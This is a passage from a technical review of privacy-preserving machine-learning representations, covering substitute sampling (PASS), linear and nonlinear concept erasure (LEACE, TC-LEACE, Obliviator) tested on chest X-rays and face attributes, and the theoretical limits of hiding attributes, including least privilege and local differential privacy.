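The motion results are the strongest. The retrained attacker did no better than guessing, while all six earlier defences leaked heavily. An activity classifier trained only on original readings also worked on the substitutes, with a gain of 97.6%, so an operator would not have to retrain it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a defender who had only half the training data and an attacker who had all of it. The gains for both private attributes stayed at zero, and the gain for activity was 95.7%.

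On the face photographs, the earlier defences left gender almost fully readable, with gains between 83.0% and 99.9%. PASS cut this to 4.9%, but also lost much of the information not designated for keeping. The gain for detecting an open mouth was 67.0%, compared with 97.6% for MaSS. A hospital or research partner who later wanted to study a new attribute might find that the substitutes no longer showed it.

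The voice results need more caution. About 80% of the recordings are of men, so always guessing "man" is right about 80% of the time. If a substitute raised the chance that the speaker was a woman from 20% to 45%, the attacker's best guess would still be "man", and the measured gain would stay at zero despite the leak. Attackers could also identify the speaker, out of 60, about half the time. Chen and colleagues count this as preserved usefulness because identity was not on their list of private attributes, but speakers might well mind being identified more than having their gender revealed. When the researchers added identity, age and accent to the list, all four gains fell to zero and digit recognition was still 99.5% accurate.

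PASS cannot hide an attribute that overlaps heavily with one it has to keep, and the paper includes a bound on how much can survive in such cases. In one test on faces, the private attribute was smiling and the attribute to keep was high cheekbones, which show most clearly in a smile. The gain was 93.7% for cheekbones but still 77.2% for smiling. A defender also has to retrain PASS whenever the list of private attributes changes.

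Several draws for the same sample could reveal more than a single draw. Suppose the pool has four substitutes. Half of the men's samples get either A or B, and the other half get either C or D. Half of the women's samples get either A or C, and the other half get either B or D. Any single substitute is equally likely for a man or a woman, but someone who submitted the same photograph twice and received both A and B would know that it showed a man. The published tests cover single draws.

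### Whose data are the substitutes?

Every sample PASS releases is a real one from someone in the pool. The method hides the user's gender by showing the recipient another person's face or motion data, which leaves that person's private attributes fully visible. The same few thousand people would appear repeatedly in records of things they never did. If a shop's camera used PASS, face-recognition software could place someone from the pool in a shop they had never visited.

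Chen and colleagues write that their work raises no ethical concern, and they do not discuss the people in the pool. In their experiments on voice data, a pool of 1,024 samples worked nearly as well as one of 4,096, and changing the share of men in the pool from 90% to 10% made little difference. A company might therefore be able to build a pool from volunteers who had agreed to this use. Artificial faces or voices might also work, though the paper does not test them. Volunteers could still be mistaken for users, and agreeing to be in a training set would not cover that.

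### Newer variants and their attackers

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, adapt adversary confusion to attributes with many values. Equal probabilities for all 10,177 people in CelebA are a poor target, because an adversary can be uncertain about thousands of people who look nothing alike and still pick out the right person among the few who look similar. Their "focal entropy" therefore groups the 16 most similar people separately and pushes the adversary towards equal probabilities within that group. The encoder splits the features into a part for the task and a part that absorbs private information, and the defender discards the second part.

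They tested the finished features with newly trained classifiers. One identified the right person 0.7% of the time, and another with about twice the capacity did so 0.9% of the time. Accuracy at predicting facial attributes was 90%. With ordinary entropy instead of focal entropy, identification accuracy was 6.1%. Even 0.9% is about 90 times the rate of random guessing, but some of that accuracy may come from the facial attributes, which the features are supposed to reveal.

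A second test used CIFAR-100, a set of object photographs. The task was to identify an object's broad category, out of 20, and the private attribute was its narrower class, out of 100. The attacker was right 16% of the time, while Klein and Nabi call 1% ideal. That ideal is impossible to reach, because knowing the category narrows the class to five options. An attacker who identified the category 82% of the time, as the task classifier did, and then guessed at random among its five classes would be right 16.4% of the time, so all of the measured leakage could have come from the task label.

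*CFD-HAR* (Gn, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to separate activity from personal attributes in motion-sensor data, and lets the user choose which of height, weight, age and gender to hide. With nothing hidden, the scores were 0.94 for recognising activity and 0.79 for recognising identity, where 1 is perfect. Hiding all four attributes lowered them to 0.77 and 0.11. Hiding height alone lowered the identity score to 0.33 and barely affected activity, at 0.93. Hiding more attributes did not always lower the identity score further. It was 0.24 with gender hidden, and 0.31 with weight and gender hidden.

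These scores come from an attribute classifier in the researchers' own system. The classifier infers identity from the attributes it predicts. Gn and colleagues do not describe an attacker retrained on the filtered data, or one that tries to recognise people directly from the filtered signal. Given the tests of MaSS and the other five defences, the low identity scores are weak evidence of protection.

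Samuelson's compressive encoding relies on a small output and a loss that pulls all examples with the same task label towards a common centre. The loss does not refer to any private attribute. The same contraction occurs in neural collapse, where it is usually incomplete. On handwritten digits, a simple classifier was right 98.61% of the time with the two-number encodings and 92.42% with the raw pixels, though the deep network that produced the encodings had already done most of the classification.

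Samuelson's proofs concern an attacker who wants to reconstruct the original input, so they do not rule out attribute inference. Even if many faces shared the same two numbers, one of those numbers could rise steadily with age, which would let an attacker estimate a person's age.

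## Can a private attribute be erased from features already computed?

A defender who cannot retrain an encoder can still change its embeddings before releasing them. The best-known method, LEACE, stops linear classifiers from predicting a chosen attribute, at least on the data used to fit LEACE. Small neural networks can usually still recover much of the information about that attribute.

Many defenders can only remove a private attribute from features that have already been computed. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove age, sex and race from the embeddings of Google's chest X-ray foundation model. Google offered the model only through a restricted online interface, so they used embeddings that were already public. Even a hospital that has a copy of such a model is unlikely to retrain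 it for every attribute it wants to hide.

### Linear guardedness

A linear classifier computes a score a·x + c, where x is the embedding, a is a list of weights and c is a constant. Its average score for a group equals the score of the group's average embedding. So if women and men have the same average embedding, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if all groups have the same average features, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the features and gives everyone the same answer. Groups with equal average features also have equal average scores under a linear classifier. Because standard training losses are convex, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score, so variation within the group cannot help the classifier.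 They also proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant answer, the group averages must be equal. Features are called linearly guarded when no linear classifier can beat a constant answer.

### How LEACE works

Setting every feature to zero would make the averages equal, but would leave nothing for the task. LEACE makes them equal with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings that any linear transformation (plus a constant) can achieve. It has four steps:

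1. Whiten the embeddings: subtract the overall average, then rescale and mix the features so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Find the direction from one group's average to the other's.
3. Remove each embedding's component along that direction.
4. Undo the whitening and add the overall average back.

As a formula, this is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding, W is the whitening matrix and P picks out the component along the direction found in step 2.

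Belrose and colleagues give an example with four people and two features. The first feature is unrelated to the attribute. The second equals the first, plus 1 for people with the attribute or minus 1 for people without it. Whitening turns (x₁, x₂) into ((3x₁ − x₂)/√5, (2x₂ − x₁)/√5).

| Has the attribute | Original | Whitened | Direction removed | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
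| No | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| No | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

The average features are originally (0, 1) for people with the attribute and (0, −1) for people without it. After whitening, the averages are (−0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), and the line between them is the direction to remove. Removing it gives both groups an average of (0, 0). In this tidy example, each person with the attribute also ends up with the same features as someone without it, so no attacker could tell them apart.

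Setting the second feature to zero would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE changes the features less because it uses the first feature to estimate the second.

A smaller change does not necessarily preserve more information. In this example, both methods leave only the first feature's information. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two erasers remove the same direction, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions after either one. Their eraser, SPLICE, preserves the covariance between the features and the task label, which can help a recipient who keeps an existing classifier but not one who retrains without that penalty.

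Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model. Afterward, logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the profession classifier raised it to 78.1%.

### What equal averages leave behind

Equal averages do not stop nonlinear attackers, who can use the kinds of pattern that the F-value misses. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embeddings, unless the defender knows in detail how the data arose.

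The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. Averages from a sample differ slightly from those of the whole population, so new people's embeddings still differ slightly between those with the attribute and those without it. A rough formula from He and colleagues gives the size of this difference. With 768 features and an eraser fitted on 10,000 people, half of whom have the attribute, an attacker who knew the direction of the difference exactly could reach an AUC of about 0.65, or about 0.55 with 100,000 people. Real attackers have to estimate the direction from their own data and do less well.

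LEACE removes only the attributes that a defender chooses and has labels for. Erasing sex may leave almost all the information about age in the features, and an attacker may want to infer an attribute the defender never considered.

### Why erasing across everyone can backfire

LEACE compares everyone who has the attribute with everyone who does not, regardless of their task labels. This causes a problem when the attribute and the task label are associated.

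Suppose a linear task score averages 10 for people with a positive task label and 0 for people with a negative one. Of those with the private attribute, 70% have a positive label, compared with 30% of those without it. The score reveals nothing about the attribute beyond the task label, but the two groups still have different averages, 7 and 3. An eraser that makes the averages equal, while keeping the 10-point gap between task labels, has to shift the groups relative to each other:

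| | Positive label | Negative label | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: with attribute | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Before: without attribute | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| After: with attribute | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| After: without attribute | 12 | 2 | 5 |

Erasure has now created conditional leakage. Someone who knows that a person's label is positive can check whether the score is closer to 8 or 12.

Performance on the task also drops. The gap between a positive person with the attribute and a negative person without it has shrunk from 10 to 6. If the two groups are the same size, such pairs make up 49% of all pairs of a positive and a negative person. The gap has grown to 14 when the positive person lacks the attribute and the negative person has it, but only 9% of pairs are of this kind. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the task AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.87.

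He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for binary labels. If the task label and the attribute are associated, and the average embedding still differs between task labels, the attribute groups cannot have the same average embedding both overall and within each task label. The conflict also applies to SPLICE, which is designed to keep the difference between task labels.

LEACE can also fail to remove conditional leakage that existed before erasure. For a two-valued attribute, it removes a single direction, which mixes signs of the attribute with signs of the task. In chest X-rays, for example, the direction that separates patients with a tube from those without could partly reflect the collapsed lungs that tubes treat. Removing that direction may leave signs of the tube itself in the features.

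### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. The hospital compares the embeddings of patients with and without a tube, first among those with a collapsed lung and then among those without one. Each comparison gives a direction, and TC-LEACE removes both, using the same whitening as LEACE. The hospital needs the tube and collapsed-lung labels to fit the transformation, but not to apply it to new embeddings.

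In the example above, TC-LEACE would leave the scores at 10 and 0. People with the attribute would still have a higher average score, so an attacker could guess the attribute from the task label (imputation). TC-LEACE allows this because a recipient who is allowed to predict the task label can make that guess anyway.

### The chest X-ray test

The X-rays came from a hospital in New Zealand, and He et al. computed the main embeddings with RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on other chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested on a third. The table gives AUCs. "Best attack" is either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on the attacker's validation data.

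| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, best attack without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, best attack within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, linear attack within each diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

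LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042, a 76% smaller loss. Neither method lowered the AUC of a small neural network much, so TC-LEACE mainly helps recipients who rely on linear classifiers.

LEACE mainly made the linear classifier worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who had already been treated. Before erasure, the classifier ranked an image of a collapsed lung with a tube above an image with neither 95% of the time. This fell to 61% after LEACE and 89% after TC-LEACE. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the rate was 89% before erasure, 81% after LEACE and 85% after TC-LEACE. These untreated cases are probably more important to detect, since a patient with a tube has usually been diagnosed already.

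An attacker who does not know the diagnosis can detect tubes with an AUC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.804 after LEACE. But LEACE leaves the connection between tubes and collapsed lungs in the features. When He and colleagues trained a neural network only to detect collapsed lungs from LEACE's output, the network's scores also predicted whether a patient had a tube, with an AUC of 0.880.

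Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE protected much against nonlinear attackers. Within each diagnosis, the best attack kept almost three quarters of its original advantage over guessing. The results were similar with two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. After LEACE, neural networks detected tubes within each diagnosis with AUCs of 0.723 and 0.731, and TC-LEACE made no clear difference.

Fitting the eraser on the embeddings being released gave better protection. In that test, the neural network's AUC for RAD-DINO within each diagnosis was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. A hospital could fit the eraser this way for a fixed archive, but not for future patients. He and colleagues did not measure how useful the embeddings remained in this setting.

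The test covers one hospital and one pair of labels. Each TC-LEACE fit also estimated a direction among 768 features from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. That may explain why the linear attack did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

### A correction that adds a leak

Weber and colleagues used another method, orthogonalization. It estimates how each private attribute shifts the average embedding, then subtracts the shift that matches each patient's actual age, sex and race. After orthogonalization, the AUC of linear classifiers predicting sex from the Google embeddings fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUC for diagnosis fell by only about 1.4%. However, they recalculated the correction on the test patients using those patients' true attributes, so linear classifiers were almost certain to fail.

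When He and colleagues applied orthogonalization to the New Zealand X-rays, tubes became easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

In the earlier example, the groups' average scores were 7 and 3, so orthogonalization would subtract 4 more from everyone with the attribute than from everyone else. Among people with a positive label, those with the attribute would then average 6 and those without it 10, although the two averages were equal before. Because the correction depends on each person's private attribute, an attacker can learn to recognise the correction.

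### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, using one attribute in each pair as the task label and the other as the private attribute. They set aside 2,035 people for exploratory work and ran the final tests on 8,142 others. The two attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated. The strongest association was between smiling and high cheekbones.

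The table shows how well the best attack did after LEACE, within each task label and averaged over the pairs.

| Encoder | AUC after LEACE | Leakage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

TC-LEACE lowered these AUCs by less than 0.01, so both methods left the private attributes almost fully exposed to an attacker with a small neural network.

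TC-LEACE preserved more task accuracy only when the two attributes were strongly associated. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, LEACE's shift between attribute groups reduced the AUC of linear classifiers by 0.031 to 0.039, depending on the encoder. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. It made little difference for the middle third and was very slightly worse for the weakest third, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. In the test that He and colleagues had planned, which covered all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

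A hospital can estimate this loss before choosing a method by using a formula from He and colleagues that requires only the original embeddings. The formula's predictions for the face attributes were wrong by about 0.003 on average. For the X-rays with RAD-DINO, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### Erasers for nonlinear attackers

Other erasers try to remove every statistical connection between the embeddings and the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on BERT embeddings of tweets and biographies. After the most successful one, nonlinear attackers were still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting race or gender than always guessing the most common value.

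Obliviator repeatedly transforms the embeddings to reduce a nonlinear measure of dependence between them and the private attribute. In its developers' tests, the attackers then did no better than guessing, but task accuracy often fell. The drop was smaller with embeddings from newer language models, and larger when the data used for erasure contained a stronger association between race and sentiment.

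*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) erases a private attribute with less loss of other information. An encoder turns each embedding into erased features. As in the information-theoretic censoring that Song and Shmatikov tested, a decoder has to rebuild the original from those features and the true private attribute. Training also penalises any remaining dependence between the features and the attribute. On BERT embeddings of biographies, attackers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, close to guessing, while profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of protection, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels.

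Simai and colleagues prove that their method works perfectly if the decoder rebuilds every embedding exactly and the erased features are independent of the attribute. Training on real data guarantees neither condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to the attribute, but gender, for example, is related to profession, since some professions employ far more women than others.

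Even if the features were independent of gender overall, gender could still be predictable from them among people in the same profession. For two-valued labels, He and colleagues prove that this must happen if the task and the attribute are associated and the features still carry task information. It need not happen with the 28 professions in this test, but the 56% figure cannot rule it out because it combines all of them.

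### Erasure inside image transmission

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (September 2026), Eid, Slim and colleagues built erasure into a system that sends images over a simulated noisy radio link. An encoder compresses each image into 128 numbers. The receiver predicts the task label, then applies a LEACE eraser fitted for that label. During training, the researchers refitted the erasers every five passes through the data, because the changing encoder could move private information into directions that the old erasers did not remove. The receiver does the erasing, so the method does not protect against someone who intercepts the signal.

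On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling and the private attribute was gender:

| | Smile accuracy | Gender attack |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 85.1% | 56.9% |
| LEACE added after training | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| Erasure during training | 86.2% | 54.8% |

The attacks were too weak to show much about privacy. An attacker who knew only whether the person was smiling could guess gender correctly 58.0% of the time, which is better than all three results. An attacker who saw only the system's smile prediction was right 57.4% of the time. The receiver computes that prediction from the erased features, so a well-trained attacker with those features should do at least as well.

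Erasing the attribute during training preserved far more smile accuracy than applying LEACE afterwards. But He and colleagues found much smaller losses when they retrained classifiers after LEACE, so accuracy may have dropped to 60.7% partly because the classifier had not adapted to the erased features.

Eid and colleagues also tried a larger attack network, trained for ten times as long. Compared with the original network, attack accuracy rose from 56.4% to 57.2% without protection, but fell from 55.2% to 53.5% with erasure. They take this as evidence of robustness, but acknowledge that the larger network may have overfitted its training data. Another, deeper network reached 57.8% against the protected features. In a separate comparison, attack accuracy was 55.3% with all the privacy measures switched off, so erasure had no measurable effect beyond compressing the image.

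The speech test had little private information to protect. The private attribute was an arbitrary division of speakers into ten groups, unrelated to how they sounded. Eid and colleagues later regrouped the speakers by the sound of their voices, and a classifier could identify a speaker's new group from the original audio 56.4% of the time. With the transmitted features, attack accuracy was 23.3% before erasure and 22.6% after, both below the 25.1% achieved by always guessing the largest group. Erasure also lowered accuracy at recognising spoken words from 93.1% to 91.3%.

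## Must protection cost accuracy, and can it be guaranteed?

Hiding a private attribute must reduce accuracy if the attribute is associated with the task label, but need not if the two are unrelated. A theorem from 2024 shows that hiding everything except the task label, a much stronger aim, is impossible for most useful features. Defenders can add calibrated noise to get guarantees that hold against every attacker, but a strong guarantee leaves little accuracy when a device sends many features.

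### The price of hiding one attribute

Suppose half of all people have a private attribute and, as in earlier examples, the task label is positive for 70% of people with the attribute and 30% of people without it. If the protected features reveal nothing about the attribute, any prediction computed from them must be positive equally often in both groups. Otherwise, an attacker could use the prediction to infer something about the attribute. Since the true labels are positive more often in one group than the other, some predictions must be wrong.

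If the model predicts a positive label for half of each group, at least 20% of each group get a wrong prediction. No other rate does better on average. Task accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80%, even if the original features predicted the label perfectly. A defender who accepts some leakage can keep more accuracy:

| Attacker's accuracy for the attribute | Highest possible task accuracy |
|---|---|
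| 50% (guessing) | 80% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 100% |

In the last row, the attacker does only as well as someone who knows the task label and nothing else.

Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a general limit of this kind. They measure the attacker's success by its advantage: how much more often it answers "has the attribute" for people who have it than for people who don't. An advantage of 0 means that the features reveal nothing, and 1 means that they reveal the attribute perfectly. If the best attacker's advantage is Adv, the task's error rates in the two groups satisfy

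Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½(√D − √Adv)²,

as long as Adv is no larger than D. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distribution of task labels differs between the groups, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

In the example, D is 0.119. With an advantage of zero, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.059, an average error of 3%. The real minimum is 20%, so the limit is correct but greatly understates the minimum error here.

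Chen and colleagues give a related limit in the paper on PASS, their method of replacing each sample with another. For protected data Z, a task label Y and a private attribute S, it is

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(Y|S).

The data's information about the task is at most its information about the private attribute plus H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the attribute is known. In the example, H(Y|S) is 0.88 bits and the label has one bit of entropy, so hiding the attribute completely loses at least 0.12 bits of information about the label. That would still allow 98.4% accuracy, so this limit is also loose. But a defender can calculate H(Y|S) from the labels before training anything.

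The limit is most informative when the private attribute determines the task label, as identity determines gender. H(Y|S) is then zero, so every bit of information about gender is also a bit about identity. The same conflict arises in reverse, when the task is to keep identity while hiding gender, accent and age. When Chen and colleagues tried this on the voice recordings used to test PASS, the normalised accuracy gain was still 30.7% for age and only 40.0% for identity.

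If the task label and the private attribute are independent, both limits allow perfect protection without losing accuracy. If the input also determines the label, a defender can achieve this by sending only the label. In Chen and colleagues' test on motion sensors, PASS came close to this result while still sending full-length recordings.

When the input does not fully determine the label, independence between the label and the private attribute may not be enough. Suppose an illness is equally common in men and women but harder to see in women's scans. The best classifier might label half of the men and three quarters of the women as ill. Its predictions would reveal something about sex, although the illness itself does not.

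Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the attacker's error rate. If H bits of uncertainty about a two-valued attribute remain after an attacker sees the features, the attacker must be wrong at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. When the features reveal nothing about an evenly split attribute, H is 1 and the bound is about 19%, though the attacker would be wrong half the time.

Nobody can measure H directly, so the experiments used the loss of the adversary that the algorithm had found instead. If that adversary is weak, the supposed guarantee is too high, and a better attacker could break it.

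### Revealing nothing but the task

Some researchers hoped for features that contain only what the task needs. This would apply the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each program only the access it needs. Stadler and colleagues defined this idea precisely and proved that it conflicts with the features' usefulness.

Their definition uses their logarithmic measure of conditional leakage, which compares an attacker who knows the features and the true task label with one who knows only the label. Both attackers make the best possible use of what they know. Features satisfy the principle at level γ if leakage is at most γ for every attribute that depends on the input and the label.

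Utility is likewise the logarithm of a ratio, the task accuracy with the features divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The theorem assumes that every label has a nonzero probability for every input. For instance, two people might disagree about whether a face is smiling, or someone might record the wrong label. Under this assumption, features with utility above γ must have leakage above γ for some attribute.

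The proof has four steps:

1. Ignore the label at first. The greatest leakage over all attributes is log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x), where P(z|x) is the probability that the encoder produces features z from input x. If the features do not depend on the input, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero.
2. Now give the attacker the true label. The formula stays the same, except that the maximum covers only inputs that could have that label.
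3. By assumption, every input could have every label. Knowing the label therefore rules out no inputs, and the greatest leakage is the same as in step 1.
4. The task label is itself one of the attributes considered in step 1, and the attacker's gain in predicting it is the utility. The greatest leakage is therefore at least as large as the utility.

For example, suppose the features raise accuracy on an evenly split task from 50% to 90%. The utility is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. An attacker must then be able to predict some attribute at least 1.8 times as accurately from the features and the label as from the label alone. Zero leakage is possible only if the features are independent of the input, which makes them useless.

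The theorem holds for every encoder and every training method. But the utility of features for a two-valued label cannot exceed one bit, so for such a task the theorem's lower bound on leakage cannot exceed one bit either. Real features often leak much more than the bound.

### Censoring one attribute and exposing another

The theorem does not identify which attribute leaks, so Stadler and colleagues tested ordinary attributes, using 13,143 face photographs with labels such as smiling, heavy makeup and an oval face. They trained a small network to predict one of 12 attributes at a time, and two attackers then tried to infer each of the others. One attacker used only the true task label, and the other also used the features from the network's last layer.

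For every task, at least one other attribute had leakage greater than the task's utility. The smile-detection network's features made it easier to tell whether a person was labelled as white. Features for detecting an oval face revealed a lot about gender.

They then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that had leaked most for each task. This reduced leakage of that attribute but increased leakage of another, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. After censoring, every task still had an attribute with leakage above its utility. A different censoring method, tested on census records, left two of four private attributes with leakage above utility.

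These results show the risk of censoring one attribute and testing only that one. They do not show that censoring always makes another attribute leak more, because the theorem implies some leakage but not an increase. The comparison with utility also depends partly on how common each label is. If 80% of people share a task label, even perfect features have a utility of only 0.32 bits, while an evenly split attribute can leak up to one bit.

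### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply when the input determines the label. In that case, a defender can send only the label, and an attacker who already knows the label learns nothing more. Stadler and colleagues note this exception, but they regard uncertain labels as more realistic.

A defender can create the exception by redefining the task as reproducing a particular network's answer. People may disagree about whether a passer-by looks surprised, but a particular emotion network's answer is a fixed function of the picture. If the kiosk computed that answer and sent only that, the recipient would learn nothing else. However, the kiosk would have to run the whole network, which split inference was designed to avoid.

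Even when a user sends only the label, others can impute private attributes from it. In the face photographs, being labelled attractive was associated with being female (the correlation with "male" was −0.31), so a user who agreed to an attractiveness score would also reveal something about their gender. Stadler and colleagues suggest that service providers test for such links and tell users about them, since no provider could list every attribute that a label might reveal.

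The theorem guarantees that some attribute will leak, but that attribute may also be artificial. Suppose four photographs, A to D, are equally common. The encoder sends 1 for A and B, and 0 for C and D. For each photograph, the true label agrees with this number 90% of the time. Among people with a positive label, A and B each account for 45% of the photographs, and C and D for 5% each.

Suppose each of these people has one of twenty equally common codes. Nine of the codes are divided among people with photograph A, another nine among people with B, and people with C and D get one code each. An attacker who knows only that the label is positive guesses the code correctly 5% of the time. An attacker who also sees the encoder's number has 18 codes to choose from when the number agrees with the label, and two when it doesn't. This attacker is right 10% of the time, which is twice as often, so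 the leakage is one bit. The same construction works for people with a negative label.

Nobody would regard such a code as a private fact. If labels were wrong only once in a million, a similar code would still double the attacker's accuracy, but only from one in two million to one in a million. With no label errors, the leakage would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that "nothing but the task" is too strict a promise for most useful features, but not that they must reveal race, health or any other attribute people care about.

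Stadler and colleagues suggest limiting the definition to attributes that an attacker could identify with a reasonable amount of computing. That might allow a better trade-off, but they haven't proved that it does.

### A guarantee against every attacker

Local differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from data that a person sends. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Suppose a phone asks its owner whether they have a disease, then reports the true answer with 75% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. The phone of a person with one true answer is then at most three times as likely to send a given report as the phone of a person with the other.

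In general, a random process M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = z]

for every output z and every two inputs x and x′. A smaller ε means stronger protection. In the survey e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If 10% of people have the disease, a "yes" report raises the probability that its sender has it to 25%. More computing power or a better classifier cannot extract anything further from the report.

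Randomised response works well for statistics about many people. If each report is wrong a quarter of the time and 30% of reports are "yes", about 10% of people have the disease, because 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. But a server that has to make a prediction about one person has only that person's report, which has a 25% chance of being wrong.

When a device applies local differential privacy to features, the guarantee covers every private attribute, including those the defender never considered. If an attribute has two values that are equally likely before the attacker sees the features, the attacker can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% when ε is 1. But the guarantee also applies to the task label, so at the same ε, nobody can predict an evenly split task label with more than 73% accuracy either.

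Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their ε values add up. If a camera sent 25 independently noised frames of the same person each second, with ε = 0.1 for each frame, the total ε would be 2.5 after one second and 150 after a minute.

### Why long lists of features need so much noise

The usual way to protect numbers is to add Laplace noise, with a scale equal to the largest possible total difference between two inputs, divided by ε. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, two lists of 64 features can differ by up to 64 in total. Even with a loose guarantee of ε = 7.5, each feature needs noise with a scale of 64/7.5, or about 8.5. The standard deviation of that noise is about 12 times the feature's range.

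The guarantee requires this much noise because it must hold for inputs that differ in every feature. With Gaussian noise, the amount needed grows only with the square root of the number of features, but the guarantee is slightly weaker because it can fail with a small probability, δ.

Zhao and colleagues compared defences on census records and face photographs. Heavy differentially private noise hid the private attributes but ruined accuracy on the task, while light noise preserved accuracy but left the attributes easy to infer. Methods that trained against an adversary offered a better compromise, but without a guarantee as strong as that of differential privacy.

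Local differential privacy also implies least privilege. If e^ε is 2, no output can be more than twice as likely for one input as for any other. The sum in the first step of Stadler and colleagues' proof is then at most 2, which limits leakage to one bit. For any ε, the leakage of any attribute is at most log₂(e^ε) bits.

Least privilege is a weaker requirement than differential privacy, so Stadler and colleagues' conclusion that least-privilege learning cannot replace differential privacy with less loss of accuracy does not follow. At a level of one bit, least privilege allows a device to send a two-valued prediction unchanged, and that prediction could be 99% accurate. Local differential privacy at the same level requires the device to randomise the prediction, so accuracy on an evenly split label cannot exceed two thirds. The extra noise protects more, because it limits what any single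 release can reveal, whereas Stadler and colleagues' measure is an average over the population.

### Noise shaped by the task

In May 2026, Ha and colleagues used the Jacobian to make local differential privacy less damaging to the task. Once they have found the directions that matter most to a public classifier, the device follows four steps:

1. Rotate the features to line up with these directions, then stretch the important directions and shrink the unimportant ones.
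2. Scale down any list of features whose total size exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add noise from a standard mechanism, spread evenly over all directions.
4. Undo the stretching and rotation.

If the first step stretches an important direction fourfold, the last step divides the noise in that direction by four. Stretching alone would achieve nothing, because larger features need more noise. The second step avoids this extra noise by limiting the size of the features, though the limit distorts unusual inputs. In most of the tests, a strict limit gave the best accuracy, so the distortion reduced accuracy less than the extra noise would have.

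The guarantee holds because the third step satisfies local differential privacy and the fourth uses no private data. The directions, the stretching and the size limit must come from public data and stay fixed, but the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows them all.

In one test, the device sent 64 features of an image, and a classifier used them to assign the image to one of ten classes. Accuracy without noise was 83.65%. The table compares Laplace noise with PrivUnit2, which sends a random direction likely to be close to the true one. The last column gives the highest accuracy the guarantee would allow an attacker guessing an evenly split private attribute.

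| ε | Laplace | Laplace, reshaped | PrivUnit2 | PrivUnit2, reshaped | Attacker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 37.5% | 99.3% |
| 7.5 | 11.8% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 49.8% | 99.9% |
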